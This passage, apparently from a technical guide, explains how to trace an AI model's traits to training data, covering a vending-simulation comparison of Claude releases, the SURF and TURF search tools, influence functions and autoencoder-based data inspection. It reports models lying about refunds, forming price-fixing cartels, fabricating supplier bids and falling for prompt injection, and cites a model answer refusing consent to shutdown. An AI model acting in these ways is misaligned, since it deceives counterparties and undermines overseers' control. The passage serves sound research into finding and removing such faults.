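Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a more serious case than the goblins, which were mostly harmless. The previous model, Opus 4.7, had received training in business skills and in dealing with adversarial agents. Anthropic found that this had contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and left that training out of Opus 4.8. It does not give the comparison behind this finding.

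The cost showed up in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation made by the company Andon Labs. A model starts with $500 and runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year, buying stock and negotiating with suppliers by email. These are the final balances at two settings for how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | $10,937 | $2,992 |
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 |

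According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, and accepted prices about twice as high. Anthropic also found Opus 4.8 somewhat more vulnerable to prompt injection, where text that an agent reads contains hidden instructions. This may be another effect of removing the training against adversarial agents.

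The removal may not account for all of the lost income. At maximum effort, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7, so it more often ran out of room and had to condense its record of events. Andon Labs suspects this made it forget things. Its balance was 73% below Opus 4.7's at maximum effort and 27% below at high effort.

In return, the worst behaviour of earlier Claude models disappeared. They had lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices, and Andon Labs found neither in Opus 4.8. The model still fixed prices with competitors, but less often. When it turned down an unethical deal, it tended to mention the risk of punishment in its reasoning, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written about integrity. A developer would have to test the model where it has no reason to expect a penalty to tell fear of punishment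 from integrity.

Comparing two releases gives weaker evidence than retraining one model without one block of data, because releases differ in many other ways. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that deceptive negotiation partly returned in the next model tested, Claude Fable 5. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. Claude Opus 5 later set a record average balance of $11,182 while fabricating supplier bids, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Without knowing how Anthropic trained these models, we can't tell whether business training was responsible again.

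The case also shows why deleting the suspect data may be a poor fix. The same training seems to have taught the model both a useful skill and a bad trait, and both weakened when Anthropic removed it. Anthropic says it is now working on training that improves business ability while keeping the model ethical. With a small dataset, a developer can try this by hand, such as by rewriting a negotiation so that the assistant still pushes for a low price but doesn't invent a rival offer.

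### Accidental links between prompts and behaviour

In both cases, investigators could name the training they suspected. Often, though, the source is an accidental pattern that nobody knew was there. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chunky Post-Training* that developers assemble training data from separate blocks, each written to teach one behaviour. If the prompts in a block share some surface feature, the model may learn to show the behaviour whenever it sees that feature.

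When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. The model could evidently compute the sum, but something about the question had triggered its habit of correcting people.

To find such faults, Murray and colleagues built a search tool called SURF, which needs only the ability to send prompts to a model:

1. The researcher describes a fault, such as contradicting a user who is right, and supplies a large pool of prompt features, such as "asks for a yes or no".
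2. A language model writes about 360 prompts, each combining up to five of these features.
3. Another model scores the answers from 0 to 100 for how badly they show the fault.
4. Features from the highest-scoring prompts get more weight in the next round, and the search repeats until the scores level off.

The search returned 75 prompts for each model. Haiku 4.5 wrongly contradicted the user on 52% of its prompts, Claude Opus 4.5 on 9%, and Tülu 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, on 85%. These rates are much higher than those in ordinary use because the prompts were chosen to cause this behavior. Paraphrasing the prompts lowered the rates only slightly, so the behavior didn't depend much on the exact wording.

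A companion tool, TURF, traces a faulty answer back to the training data, which Ai2 has published for Tülu 3. A language model first lists ten features of every training prompt and ten of every training answer. Given a faulty answer, TURF identifies the features that make it faulty and finds the 1,000 most similar answer features in the training data. It then counts the features of the prompts paired with those answers. The most common prompt feature that also appears in the user's prompt is the suspected trigger.

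Tülu 3 sometimes wrote unwanted code when users wrote formally. TURF linked this to elaborate vocabulary in the coding data, where one dataset supplied 85% of the roughly 2,000 uses of "elucidate". Tülu 3 also sometimes claimed that Ai2 had made other companies' models. Only 220 of its 940,000 training prompts were about who made it, and they apparently didn't make it clear enough that the answer applied only to Tülu.

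These links are correlations, but Murray and colleagues tested another one by retraining. About 250 examples taught Tülu 3 to reject false claims about inventions. In one, the user asks when James Watt invented the airplane, and the assistant explains that he didn't. The trained model also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod. The examples fit both "reject false claims" and "reject any claim in this format".

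The researchers trained new models with different numbers of these rejections and of examples in which the assistant accepts a true claim. With fewer rejections or more acceptances, the models denied fewer true claims and still rejected over 90% of the false ones. Removing the larger dataset that the 250 examples came from, about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back, also reduced the denials. The fault therefore came from the 250 examples, and other data made it worse.

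Of these cases, this one is the most like a set of anchor examples, because the examples were few and demonstrated the behaviour directly. It supports adding good plans to a set where the assistant has seen only bad ones. It doesn't show that 250 examples would have the same effect on their own, since the model learned them alongside hundreds of thousands of others.

Accidental links in training data can also distort tests of ability. Murray and colleagues rewrote 1,500 reasoning questions in a layout that Tülu 3 had seen mostly with one-word answers. Its answers became 70% shorter and its accuracy fell by 14%, while Qwen2-7B, which hadn't been trained on that data, hardly changed. A developer who sees a drop in ability after training should check whether the test questions look like the training examples.

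Murray and colleagues studied only single exchanges and traced faults only to fine-tuning examples. Later reinforcement learning can strengthen or weaken what a model learned from those examples.

### Estimating the influence of each example

TURF compares texts and never looks at the model's weights. Influence functions, a method from statistics, use the weights to estimate how adding one training example would change a particular output. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, made the method fast enough for language models with up to 52 billion parameters. For a training example z and a measured output f, such as the log-probability of an answer, the influence is

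influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

The last term, ∇L(z, θ), measures how the loss on the example changes with each weight, which determines how training on the example would move the weights. The first, ∇f(θ), measures how the answer's log-probability changes with each weight. H describes the curvature of the total training loss, so multiplying by H⁻¹ reduces movement in directions that would quickly worsen the fit to the rest of the data. Computing H⁻¹ exactly is infeasible for a large model, so Grosse and colleagues approximate it.

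"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" looked for the training texts that most influenced an answer in which an assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, these texts merely shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing". In the largest model, they included a science-fiction scene where the computer Hal doesn't want its crew to leave. This suggests that the larger model drew on stories with a similar theme, which fits the persona account.

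A training text with an influence of 1 would multiply the probability of the whole answer by e, or about 2.7. None of the texts found had that much influence on any of the eight plotted answers, and values above 0.1 were rare. In a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of texts accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the answer. Most answers therefore came from many texts together.

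A disposition is hard to trace when many training examples each contribute a little to it. Suppose, for illustration, that each of fifty replies adds 0.06 to the log-probability of an answer that deflects a difficult conversation. Each reply makes that answer only about 6% more likely, so none of them would attract attention. If the influences add up, the fifty replies together make the answer about 20 times (e³) as likely. A developer should therefore add up the influences of all the replies that share a feature and compare that total with the total for the rest.

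Even the total could mislead, because the formula describes a small change around the finished model. It misses large reorganizations during training and effects that two examples have only in combination. Grosse and colleagues also studied pretraining rather than fine-tuning. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested the method on several tasks and found that it performed poorly in most settings. They attribute this to errors in approximating H⁻¹, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged and, most fundamentally, that a change in the weights need not correspond to a change in behaviour.

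### Inspecting data through a model's features

Bhalla and colleagues look for patterns across a whole dataset instead of scoring examples one by one. They work with preference data, in which each prompt has a chosen answer and a rejected one. Training on this data makes answers like the chosen one more likely.

They run both answers through a model and use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activations into many features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognizable concept, such as refusal or religious doctrine. The researchers group features that tend to occur together. They also group the examples by the concepts that appear in either answer, without regard to which answer was chosen. For a group of examples B and a group of features R, they calculate

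Δ = (average of chosen minus rejected for R, inside B) − (the same average outside B).

A positive Δ means the preferences in B favour the concept more than those in the rest of the data do. Subtracting the average outside B removes differences found across the whole dataset, such as chosen answers being longer than rejected ones.

Bhalla and colleagues tested the predictions by training Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci, a public preference dataset, and comparing its answers before and after. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the groups of features changed. A second version, which covers concepts that the data favour only for certain kinds of prompt, accounted for 58%. Many of those kinds of prompt made up about 0.1% of the data, which may be too little to change the model noticeably. The comparison used prompts from Dolci itself, so it doesn't show that the method can predict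 how changes spread to new subjects.

The inspection showed that some of the chosen answers in Dolci complied with unsafe requests, and the model's safety score fell after training, as predicted. The version for specific prompts suggested that the model would become more flattering about users' speculative physics theories, and it did.

Someone with fifty replies has no rejected answers to compare them with, but could use the model's own original answers instead, as developers do when they project training data onto persona vectors. A pattern found in fifty pairs would still be much less certain than one found in a large dataset. The features an autoencoder learns also depend partly on chance. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that features which don't reappear when the autoencoder is retrained often describe capital letters, punctuation or fragments of words. A developer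 looking for accidental surface patterns needs those features, so the auditor's simple counts are still worth doing.

### Removing examples and retraining

All these methods produce suspects. To establish that some examples cause a trait, a developer has to take them out, train again and see whether the trait weakens. OpenAI and Anthropic can't easily do this for every suspicion about a very large training run, but a developer with fifty replies can:

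1. Measure how often the trait appears in several models trained on the full set, in the original model and in models trained on a neutral set.
2. Sort the replies into groups by the features under suspicion, such as "recommends a therapist" or "drafted by an older model". A reply can belong to more than one group.
3. Rewrite one group at a time so that the replies answer the same prompts without the feature.
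4. Train several models on each altered set, with the same settings as before, and compare the rates.

Rewriting replies is better than deleting them, because deletion also reduces the number of training updates, which alone might weaken the trait.

The developer needs 24 runs to train the original version and the five altered versions, one for each group, four times each. Graham and colleagues' Gemma-3 adapters each took about five minutes to train, so at that rate the 24 runs would take about two hours. Removing one reply at a time would take 200 runs and probably show nothing, because the other 49 replies would still teach the same trait.

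Groups of training examples can hide each other's effects. If examples that recommend a therapist and examples that end the reply quickly both teach the assistant to deflect, rewriting only one group may change very little. The developer should then rewrite both together. The developer can also add each suspect group separately to an otherwise neutral training set to test whether it can produce the trait on its own.

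If the trait is just as common after training on the neutral set, the replies probably aren't the source, and rewriting them won't remove the trait.
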